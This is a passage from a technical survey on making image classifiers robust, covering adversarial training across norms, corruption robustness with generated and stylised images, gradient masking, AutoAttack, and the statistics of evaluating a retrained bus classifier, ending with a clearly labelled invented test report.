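| Both, worst example | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The ℓ1-trained network kept most of its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, while the ℓ∞-trained network lost most of its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack. Training on both attacks gave the best protection against an attacker who can choose either one, but the resulting network was 4 to 5 points less accurate under each attack than a network trained on that attack alone. Training on both also takes longer, because each added attack requires a separate search for every image.

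Tramèr and Boneh used the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues to prove that some conflict between robustness to different norms can be unavoidable. In that data, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move all 10,000 weak features to the wrong side but can't flip the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but could move the weak ones by only 0.0002 each.

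For both a bus under the ℓ∞ attack and a train under the ℓ1 attack, the strong feature usually points to "bus" and the weak ones lean towards "train". The two inputs have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Accuracy under the two attacks therefore adds up to 100%, and the average can't exceed 50%. The CIFAR-10 networks did better than that, so photographs must contain some features that resist both attacks.

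Training against ℓ∞ pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. When an attacker could rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to 3 pixels, the ordinary network scored 5.9% and the ℓ∞-trained network about 9%. A network trained on rotations and shifts scored about 83% on them but 0% under the ℓ∞ attack. A network trained on both scored 65.7% when the attacker could choose either one, and 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change. A network that resists each attack separately may therefore still fail when they are combined.

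A network can also appear robust in a new norm when it isn't. On handwritten digits, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network scored 78.1% against PGD in the ℓ2 norm, but only 14.0% against an attack that used predicted labels instead of gradients. Its first layer had learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3, the largest perturbation allowed in training. Most of a digit image is black background with value 0, where small changes have no effect and the gradient is zero. An ℓ2 attack can raise a few of these pixels above 0.3, but PGD can't use a zero gradient to find which ones to raise. Training on all three norms masked the gradients in the same way, and the resulting network scored at most 52.4% when Tramèr and Boneh included gradient-free attacks.

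### Attacks that the trainer did not foresee

Tramèr and Boneh could train on both attacks because they knew both in advance. But advertisers can wait until an ad blocker is in use and then try a new attack to get past it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, studied attacks that were not anticipated in training, using 100 ImageNet classes. They trained 48 networks, each on one attack at one strength, and tested networks trained in the usual norms on six other attacks, including warped images and artificial fog and snow. A network scores 100 if it does as well as networks trained on the test attack itself.

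| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, ℓ∞ attack | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 1200/255 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

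Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4/255 to 16/255 made the networks more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but less robust to the others, and it reduced clean accuracy by 9 points. Someone who looked only at ℓ∞ results would choose the larger budget and miss the lost robustness to other attacks. Training in the ℓ2 norm gave more robustness to attacks not used in training, at a similar clean accuracy.

A revised version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues' *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), moved to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and eight attacks. In each attack, PGD searches over settings such as the brightness of every snowflake, the colours of overlaid polygons or the direction in which each part of the image stretches, instead of over the pixels. The researchers also had people check that the altered images kept their labels.

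| Network and training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Average of eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L, more photographs, no attacks | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, no attacks | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

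The ResNet-50 rows allow a fair comparison because only the training differs. Adversarial training helped against attacks it had not included, but the network still got at least 86% of those images wrong. The last two rows are harder to interpret, since those networks are larger and learned from far more photographs. They do show that a network can resist the new attacks about as well as an adversarially trained one without resisting small pixel changes. (The paper's tables disagree on DINOv2's score under the ℓ∞ attack. One gives 15.3% and the other 27.7%.)

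The networks also have different weaknesses. The adversarially trained ViT-B/16 scored 52.6% when the attack altered the image's JPEG coding, but 8.1% against coloured polygons. DINOv2 scored 14.3% against the JPEG attack and 46.2% against the polygons. Starting adversarial training from a network like DINOv2 might therefore keep both strengths. Huang and colleagues start from its successor, DINOv3, but they report results only for attacks in the usual norms, so we don't know whether the resistance to polygons survives adversarial training.

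ConvNeXt-V2's 0.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack also suggests that adding generated images without training on attacked images would not make a classifier robust to such attacks. Extra images help ordinary training lower the average loss, but nothing in that training stops the loss from rising steeply in some direction close to each image. In *Is Synthetic Data All We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained only on generated images were more vulnerable to adversarial changes than networks trained on photographs, although mixing the two kinds of image helped.

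### Noise, fog and low contrast

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust to some common corruptions, such as noise, but less robust to others, such as fog and low contrast. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained this difference by the corruptions' frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. High-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, as noise does, and low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, as fog does.

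Huang and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They examined which frequencies PGD used to fool different CIFAR-10 networks and found that adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to high frequencies. A network that relies less on fine detail has to rely more on large shapes and broad differences in brightness, which fog and low contrast weaken.

These corruptions also far exceed the usual pixel budget. If the average brightness is 0.5, halving the contrast moves a white pixel from 1.0 to 0.75. That is 64 steps on the 256-step scale, eight times the CIFAR-10 budget, so adversarial training never includes changes this large.

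Resistance to snow optimised to cause errors is also different from resistance to ordinary snow. Kang and colleagues found that faint snowflakes with optimised brightness caused more errors than heavy random snowfall.

### Generated images in the style of paintings

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained against corruptions without any attack. They reused one million generated images per dataset from Wang, Pang and colleagues, and repainted some of them:

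1. Fill about half of every batch with generated images and the rest with photographs.
2. Choose some images at random, more often generated ones than photographs, and repaint each in the style of one of 1,000 paintings.
3. Apply random standard transformations, such as rotations and colour changes. On CIFAR, leave out the generated images that already have a new style.
4. Train in the ordinary way.

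For step 2, a fixed network turns both the image and the painting into feature channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Write c for one channel of the image, s for the same channel of the painting, μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation. The method replaces c with

$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

and a second network turns the result back into a picture. Each channel stays strong and weak in the same places, which preserves the layout, but takes on the overall level and spread of the painting's channel, which carry much of its texture and colour. A truck keeps its outline and gets the surface of an oil painting.

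Siedel and colleagues trained networks with each combination of ingredients. "Corrupted" is the average accuracy over many types of corruption:

| Added to training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 24.6% |
| Generated images | 80.3% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 33.7% |
| Styles | 78.9% | 62.3% | 64.2% | 34.8% |
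| Transformations | 81.9% | 65.9% | 68.0% | 39.4% |
| Styles and transformations | 82.1% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 44.4% |
| All three | 82.4% | 71.6% | 73.1% | 48.0% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the gain comes from the styles and transformations. Generated images add 3 points by themselves and 1.5 points when combined with the other two. Each figure is from the best of three runs, so some of the 1.5-point gain could be luck. Generated images help more on TinyImageNet, perhaps again because the generator was trained on all of ImageNet.

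With random erasing, added noise and 600 epochs of training, the method reached 74.9% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. NoisyMix, previously the best method without generated images, scored 72.8% after equally long training. On CIFAR-10, the method scored 93.5% and NoisyMix 92.8%. Repainting increased the time per epoch on CIFAR-100 from 18 to 48 seconds. Adding a common augmentation that blends pairs of images lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by 2.5 points.

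Repainting makes the generated images look much less like photographs. Repainting half of the CIFAR-100 images raised their FID from 3.3 to 13.1, yet accuracy on corrupted images was highest when about half were repainted. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that lower FID gave better results, but they were training against pixel attacks. Siedel and colleagues think the paintings replace the generator's slightly wrong textures with arbitrary ones, so the network learns from the shapes. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much their networks rely on shape.

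They also trained TinyImageNet classifiers on generated images alone. With repainting, such a classifier was almost as accurate on clean photographs as one trained normally on real photographs, and more accurate on corrupted ones. Training only on generated images can therefore give good robustness to corruption, though not to attack.

Anyone who copies the method should be careful when using validation results to choose the share of generated images, because those results will make too large a share look best. The generator learned from all the training photographs, including those that a trainer later sets aside for validation, so its images resemble the validation photographs more than they resemble new ones.

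### Other ways to train for corruptions

A diffusion model can also alter existing photographs with little computation. In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023) added a random amount of noise to each training photograph, removed it in a single denoising step and trained on the result with the original label. After heavy noise, a dog can end up looking like a building, so some labels are wrong. But those images are also visibly poor in quality, and the network learned to be less confident about poor-quality images.

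DiffAug slightly improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet corruptions at the highest severity, from 17.9% to 20.9%, and lowered its accuracy on clean photographs by only 0.2 points. Two older augmentations used together, AugMix and DeepAugment, brought the same type of network to 39.5% on the corruptions, and adding DiffAug raised that to 41.2%. DiffAug is a useful supplement, but AugMix and DeepAugment are the better place to start.

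When trainers know which corruption to expect, they can guide the prompts to generate images with it. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned their depth network on such images, and just ten made a large difference for defocus blur. Text guidance produced more realistic fog, which grew denser with distance, but guidance by photographs usually gave lower errors. The generator couldn't produce camera noise, perhaps because "noise" has too many meanings. This hardly matters, since a program can add noise to a photograph directly.

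### New photographs and new places

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared about 200 ImageNet networks and found that robustness to artificial changes carried over little, if at all, to natural variation in new photographs. Larger and more varied training sets improved robustness to natural variation in several cases.

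The viewpoint experiment of Ruan and colleagues fits this finding, since it produced large gains on rendered views but only small ones on photographs. DiffAug likewise helped only slightly on sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet objects. Training on artificial images can still help on photographs, but only if the images resemble the photographs in the respect that causes the failure.

The most encouraging example is Yeo and colleagues' wildlife experiment, in which a ResNet-50 scored 11 points higher when trained with guided images than with unguided ones. They retrained only its last layer, so the earlier layers must already have produced features that distinguish the animals at the new sites. Retraining the last layer is therefore a sensible first attempt for other natural shifts too.

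A less targeted test ran the depth network, trained on one collection of rooms, on a different collection called Replica. Training with images from adversarial prompts reduced the error from 5.38 to 4.96, compared with 5.16 for repainting the training photographs in random styles and 5.01 for DeepAugment. The differences between the methods are small, and the two older ones, random repainting and DeepAugment, need no text-to-image model.

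### Backgrounds as spurious cues

Adversarial training can make a network rely more on the background. Suppose the blue value of a background pixel averages 0.3 higher over water than over land, while a detail of the bill differs by 0.02 between waterbirds and landbirds. To erase a difference, an attacker must move each average to the midpoint, which takes a change of 0.15 for the background but only 0.01 for the bill. A budget of 8/255, about 0.03, is enough for the bill but not for the background. Adversarial training will therefore push the bill's weight towards zero and keep the background's.

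In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found this effect in tests of twenty adversarially trained networks, which relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did. In their analysis of linear models, training in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm increased reliance on the spurious cue, while training in the ℓ∞ norm did so only when the cue was larger in scale than the true features, as in the example of the bill. This is one reason to hesitate before choosing ℓ2 training for its better results against unforeseen attacks.

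Generated images can directly correct a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue by supplying the combinations of class and cue missing from the training data. Yeo and colleagues did this for their stricter version of Waterbirds, where the group-based training of Sagawa and colleagues can't help because the rare groups have no training images. Prompts guided by text descriptions of the test settings gave 84.0% accuracy on a balanced test set. With example photographs instead of text, the best results were 77.3% using CLIP embeddings and 83.6% using another technique. All these results depended on guiding the search with information about what the new settings looked like. A trainer who hasn't noticed the cue wouldn't know what to describe, and would first need to search for failures with a method such as that of Wiles and colleagues.

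Another option is to replace the classifier. Huang and colleagues describe classifiers that add noise to an image, use a diffusion model to remove it once for each possible class, and choose the class whose result is closest to the original. These classifiers have been robust to pixel attacks and, even without balanced training data, to spurious cues. But with 1,000 classes, every prediction needs at least 1,000 denoising runs, which is too slow for most uses.

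### The methods compared

The most useful experiment for choosing between methods would retrain one copy of a classifier on generated scenes and another on pixel attacks, with the same amount of computation, and test both copies on both kinds of failure. None of these studies did this. A rough calculation suggests that searching for scenes need not take more computation than pixel attacks. One epoch of ten-step PGD on ImageNet takes about 13 million forward and backward passes. Ruan and colleagues' initial search for bad viewpoints took 4.5 million renders, each with one forward pass, though a render may take longer than a pass through the classifier.

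In the table, "not measured" marks a combination that none of these experiments tested.

| Method | Small pixel changes | Common corruptions | Unusual poses and viewpoints | Spurious backgrounds | Access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one norm | Large gain in that norm, uneven in others | Better on noise, worse on fog and low contrast | Almost no gain on rotation | Can get worse | Weights | Many passes per image, lower clean accuracy |
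| Adversarial training, several attacks | Large gain on every attack used | Not measured | Large gain on rotation if training includes it | Not measured | Weights | One search per attack |
| Adversarial training with generated images | Largest gain in the trained norm | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Weights | Generation and long training |
| Rendered scenes | Not measured | Not measured | Large gain on renders, small on photographs | Not measured | Weights to retrain, queries to search | 3D models and rendering |
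| Text-to-image scenes | No protection without an attack | Lower error in a depth network | Not measured | Gain if prompts supply the missing combinations | Weights to retrain, queries or gradients to search | Generation and checking labels |
| Stylised generated images | Not measured | Large gain, mostly from styles and transformations | Not measured | Not measured | Weights | Epochs about 2.7 times as long |
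| Denoising front end | Gain for small ℓ2 changes | Moderate gain | Not measured, none likely | Not measured | Queries | Slower predictions |

### An attacker who controls the pixels

The owner of an ad blocker should use adversarial training, because it is the only method in the table that has given an undefended network much worst-case protection without slowing its predictions. Adding generated images is worthwhile if the owner can accept the longer training. Starting from a strong general-purpose network saves time and may help against other kinds of attack.

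The budget should stay moderate because, in Kang and colleagues' results, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 gave nearly all the benefit against unforeseen attacks, and larger budgets reduced it. If advertisers can also rotate an image or change a few pixels by a large amount, the owner should add those attacks to the training and use the worst example for each image. Each added attack lengthens training and lowers accuracy against the others by a few points, so it makes sense to include only attacks that are practical for an advertiser.

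Large visible changes such as coloured polygons need separate treatment. Zimmerli and colleagues got good results by fine-tuning on random geometric masks, but they didn't test their networks against masks that an attacker had optimised. Anyone who expects such attacks should search for the worst mask colours and positions during training.

### A bus seen from odd angles

Rendered scenes are the best choice for the turned bus, because a renderer gives exact control of the pose and a correct label. Training on pixel attacks hardly helps even with rotation in the plane of the picture, and a text-to-image model may not produce the viewpoint given in the prompt.

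The trainer can begin with evenly spaced poses over a wide range, which exposed more of VGG-16's failures than gradient search did. If the classifier already handles most of these poses, an optimised search is worthwhile, since its advantage was largest on strong networks. The renders should include many makes of bus, many streets and many kinds of light.

The trainer must then decide how much of the network to retrain. Retraining only the last layer is quick to try and was enough for the wildlife cameras. If the network still confuses turned buses with trains, the trainer will have to update the earlier layers too. Ruan and colleagues' proportion of one render for every 32 photographs is a reasonable starting point. The trainer should also photograph some real buses from the same angles, since the gains on renders may not carry over to photographs.

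### A closed model reachable only by queries

A firm that rents a classifier can at least find out where it fails. The caption search by Wiles and colleagues and the attribute search by Le Coz and colleagues both only require querying the classifier. The attribute search took about 15,000 queries to find the worst conditions. The firm can then send photographs taken in those conditions to a person.

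For fog, blur and noise, the firm can process each photograph before sending it. Sastry and colleagues compared several ways to do this with an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Processing before classification | Worst corruptions | Clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 76.2% |
| Average over several copies, each denoised in one step | 27.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of the original and one copy restored in many steps | 30.6% | 74.4% |

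The third method is better when the firm pays per query, because it needs only two queries per photograph. It also gives the highest accuracy on corrupted images and loses less accuracy on clean ones. The restoration runs on the firm's own hardware and takes about ten times as long as the one-step copies. Both methods average class scores, so if the service returns only labels, the firm would have to take a majority vote instead, which needs more than two copies.

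Salman and colleagues' denoised smoothing is the natural option against small pixel changes, though its guarantee covers only changes within a small budget. None of these front ends corrects the orientation of a rotated bus. If the firm depends on recognising rotated buses, it can train a small bus classifier on renders and photographs and use it alongside the rented model. When the two disagree, a person can decide, and the firm can send confirmed errors to the rented model's owner, who can retrain it.

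## Testing the retrained classifier

A retrained classifier can do well on a test because it has improved or because the test is too easy. Images that fooled the old classifier make an especially easy test, even if the trainer kept them out of the new training set.

### Search again with the new weights

In Jain and colleagues' VGG-16 experiment, accuracy after retraining was 93.6% on the old scenes but 79.7% on scenes from a new search. A tester should therefore repeat the search against the retrained network, with at least as many steps and tries as before. If accuracy is much lower on the new images than on the old ones, the old images gave too high an estimate of the gain. If accuracy on the new images is no higher than the original network's accuracy under the same search, retraining has not helped.

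Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined a defence against pixel changes that trains a second network partly on adversarial examples made for a first. An iterated attack generates those examples, and the second network's other adversarial examples all come from one-step attacks. Under a new iterated attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, about 4/255, the second network had 16% accuracy. PGD training gave over 70% at the same budget.

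Athalye and colleagues also ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete by someone who knows exactly how it works. If the trainer then changes the network, someone has to design a new attack for it.

### AutoAttack

For small pixel changes, the standard test is AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They wanted a test without settings to tune, because a poor choice of step size or loss in PGD can make a weak network look robust. AutoAttack combines four attacks:

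1. **APGD with the usual loss.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set points it checks its progress, and if too few recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and goes back to the best image so far.
2. **Targeted APGD with a different loss.** It aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB.** It uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, and succeeds if that change is within the budget.
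4. **Square Attack.** This black-box attack uses only class scores.

An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. This is stricter than reporting accuracy under the strongest single attack, because different attacks can succeed on different images.

The second attack needs its own loss because the usual one, cross-entropy, can lose its gradient. When the network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the raw class scores by 100 can cause this without changing any label. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form, with z_y for the correct class's raw score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

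$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every class score by 100 doesn't change the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. One published network kept 79.7% accuracy when the APGD attack used cross-entropy, but 41.2% when it used the targeted version of DLR.

Square Attack is included because the other three attacks can fail on networks with misleading gradients. One network in Croce and Hein's tests had 79.3% clean accuracy and a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, and the two versions of APGD reduced its accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%. Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. *Square Attack* (2019) reports a similar result on a different network, where gradient masking also weakened some other black-box attacks.

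Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

Targeted APGD is much slower than the untargeted version. Testing a CIFAR-10 network on an H100 graphics card, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 70.3% robust accuracy in 272 seconds with untargeted APGD and cross-entropy, and 67.3% in 1,938 seconds with targeted APGD. Their own untargeted attack, which starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR, gave 67.4% in 275 seconds. A trainer could use an attack like this to compare settings, then run the full AutoAttack on the final network.

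### Signs of gradient masking

A low score under AutoAttack is reliable bad news, because the attack has produced the images that cause the errors. A high score could also come from gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of it:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- A very large budget does not bring accuracy to zero. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace any image with any other, so a working attack should always succeed.
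- Random changes within the budget cause errors where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. One of the seven replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves this code the same, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Combined with adversarial training, the defence scored 80% on CIFAR-10 against its designers' white-box attack. Adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered this to 67%, the second sign in the list. Athalye and colleagues then kept the code when running the network forwards but used a smooth approximation of it to compute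 the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the code.

Passing the five checks does not prove that the gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat the list as sufficient, since some networks with masked gradients show none of the signs. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), no single procedure yet works for every kind of system.

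### A ballot reader that seemed unbreakable

Gradient masking can occur without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They then ran APGD with cross-entropy and with a form of DLR for two classes, which keeps only the top of the fraction. Some networks had trained on clearly empty or filled bubbles, and others also on ambiguous marks. The table shows robust accuracy as the budget grows:

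| Network and training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks | DLR | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
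| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | DLR | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

A working attack could not produce the first row, because a budget of 255/255 lets it turn an empty bubble into a full one. The third and fifth rows show accuracy rising with the budget, which also suggests the attack is not working properly.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to rounding. For one filled mark, the network's raw scores were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "empty". The probability of "empty" was therefore about e⁻⁹⁷·⁸, or 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computer rounded to zero. This made the loss gradient zero at every pixel. A similar mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ for "empty", and its gradient was not zero. Any classifier this confident, including one for buses, could have the same problem.

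### When AutoAttack is not enough

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a network that adds random noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack but 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps, a sign that AutoAttack had missed something. The researchers then made adversarial examples on a copy of the network that combined the layers by a simple average, and used them on the original, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

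Another check tests the attack itself. The tester retrains only the classifier's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then sees whether the attack finds it. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed this check only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness.

A faulty attack can also make a classifier look less robust than it is. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. They recommend saving the attacked images and using a separate program to run the original network on them. That program can also check the size of each change.

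A classifier with a front end, such as a denoiser, needs to be tested with an adaptive attack that takes both into account. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and restore each image before classification. One defence, called Hyperprior, looked robust until adaptive attacks made its accuracy collapse, while another, designed to restore more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy.

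RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy next to each AutoAttack score and flags networks on which AutoAttack may be unreliable. On CIFAR-100, the *MeanSparse* network scores 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the strongest known attack.

### Test each trained network

The same training recipe can produce a sound network in one run and a masked one in the next. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings and different random seeds:

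| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A trainer who compared only clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would choose the unstable network, although it is about half as robust as the other. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. Seven of ten runs were unstable with a batch size of 256, all ten with 128, and none with 512. These runs gave relatively little weight to the robust term of TRADES. With twice that weight, only one of ten runs at the smallest batch size was unstable.

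### New objects, backgrounds and prompts

Generated test images must differ from the training images in more than pose. Suppose a trainer has 30 bus models, 40 backgrounds and 100 poses, which make 120,000 images. If the trainer sets aside a random tenth for testing, nearly every test image will show a bus and a background from the training set, so a network could do well by memorising the 30 buses.

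Setting aside six bus models and eight backgrounds prevents this. The remaining 24 buses and 32 backgrounds give 76,800 training images, and the new buses on new backgrounds give 4,800 test images. Images in which only the bus or only the background is new help find the cause of a bad result. If the network does well on old buses with new backgrounds but poorly on new buses with old backgrounds, the training set needs more bus models. If the reverse is true, the training set needs more backgrounds.

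For text-to-image scenes, the trainer should set aside whole prompts for testing, together with their paraphrases. "A school bus in the snow" and "a snowy road with a school bus" belong on the same side of the split. When photographs are used as starting points, all the images generated from one photograph should also stay on the same side.

The next test uses images from a second renderer or generator. If the gain disappears even though the network still recognises ordinary poses in these images, the network probably learned the first program's textures or lighting. A successful test still leaves some doubt, because two generators may have learned from the same web photographs and make similar mistakes.

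### Photographs of the same condition

The test should use real photographs that show the condition the retraining was meant to repair. For turned buses, the tester should photograph different buses from the angles that caused failures and run the old and new networks on the same pictures. A gain on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of improvement on turned buses. If the new network does much better on renders but no better on photographs, the repair has failed. The tester also needs photographs of trains and lorries from the same angles, to check whether the new network labels them as buses too often.

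The way an image reaches the classifier can also change the result. When Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned their ballot images, accuracy on unattacked bubbles fell from over 99% to under 90% and stayed there until they added a denoiser. Printing also weakened some attacks. At a budget of 16/255, a small network misclassified every attacked empty bubble in digital form but classified them all correctly after printing, scanning and denoising. The attack did not account for the printer or the denoiser, so an attacker who accounted for them might succeed more often. For a road camera, the tester should use images from that camera, with its usual compression.

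### Accuracy by class and group

Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on one class falls. In a test with ten equally common classes, if nine gain 2 points each and one loses 10, the average rises by 0.8 points. The report should therefore list clean accuracy for each class and show, with counts, which wrong labels have become more common.

Under attack at 16/255, for example, the small ballot network trained with ambiguous marks had a robust accuracy of 50%. It still recognised every filled bubble, but read every empty one as filled. An attacker who prints the ballots needs only the errors on empty bubbles. In Mahmood and colleagues' example, a success rate of just 10% reverses a two-point lead in a race that 12% of voters leave blank.

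Rare groups, such as buses at night or on their side, need separate tests for the same reason. If they make up 1% of the test set, newly misclassifying half of them lowers average accuracy by only half a point. Testers should choose the classes and groups that matter most before the test, because some in a long list will appear to get worse by chance. With ImageNet's 50 test photographs per class, a class accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Even if none of 1,000 classes had changed, a test at the usual 95% level would flag roughly 25 as worse.

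### How many images a test needs

If a network gets a share p of n independent test images right, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 797 correct out of 1,000, the standard error is 0.0127, so accuracy is 79.7% with a margin of about 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues attacked only 100 images, so their final figure of 11% has a margin of about 6 points. That sample is large enough to show that 62% was far too high, but not to distinguish 11% from 14%.

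Rare failures require much larger tests. To measure a failure rate q to within a tenth of its own value, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-q)}{0.1^2\,q}$$

images. For a failure rate of 0.5%, this is about 76,000. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.5% takes only 600 random images without an error.

Comparing two networks on the same images reduces the uncertainty, because only images on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. If retraining fixes b of n images and breaks c, the gain and its margin are

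$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the retrained classifier and the original are tested on the same 1,000 images, and the retrained one corrects 40 of the original's errors but gets 20 images wrong that the original got right. Accuracy rises by 2.0 percentage points with a margin of error of 1.5 points, so the gain is probably real. If each classifier were tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, the margin would be about 3.5 points at 80% accuracy, too wide to show such a gain.

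These formulas assume independent images, but 800 renders of the same bus are not independent. With m images of each object and a correlation ρ between results for the same object, n images are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 4,800 renders of six new buses are equivalent to only about 59 independent images. Rendering more poses of these buses would barely raise that number, so it is better to add more buses.

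### A test report for the bus classifier

The following report is an invented example. All its numbers are made up, apart from the margins, which follow from the formulas above.

A trainer has retrained a vehicle classifier on renders of rotated buses. The tester runs the same pose search against the original and the retrained network, using 200 bus models and backgrounds that were not in training, and keeps the worst scene found for each bus model. Each photograph shows a different vehicle.

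| Test | Images | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, all classes | 10,000 | 94.1% ± 0.5 | 93.9% ± 0.5 |
| Ordinary photographs, buses | 1,000 | 95.2% ± 1.3 | 95.6% ± 1.3 |
| Ordinary photographs, trains | 1,000 | 93.0% ± 1.6 | 91.0% ± 1.8 |
| Scenes that fooled the original network | 176 | 0% | 94.3% ± 3.4 |
| New pose search against each network | 200 | 12.0% ± 4.5 | 81.0% ± 5.4 |
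| New pose search, second renderer | 200 | 15.5% ± 5.0 | 74.0% ± 6.1 |
| Photographs of turned buses | 400 | 48.0% ± 4.9 | 71.5% ± 4.4 |
| Photographs of overturned buses | 60 | 8.3% ± 7.0 | 15.0% ± 9.0 |
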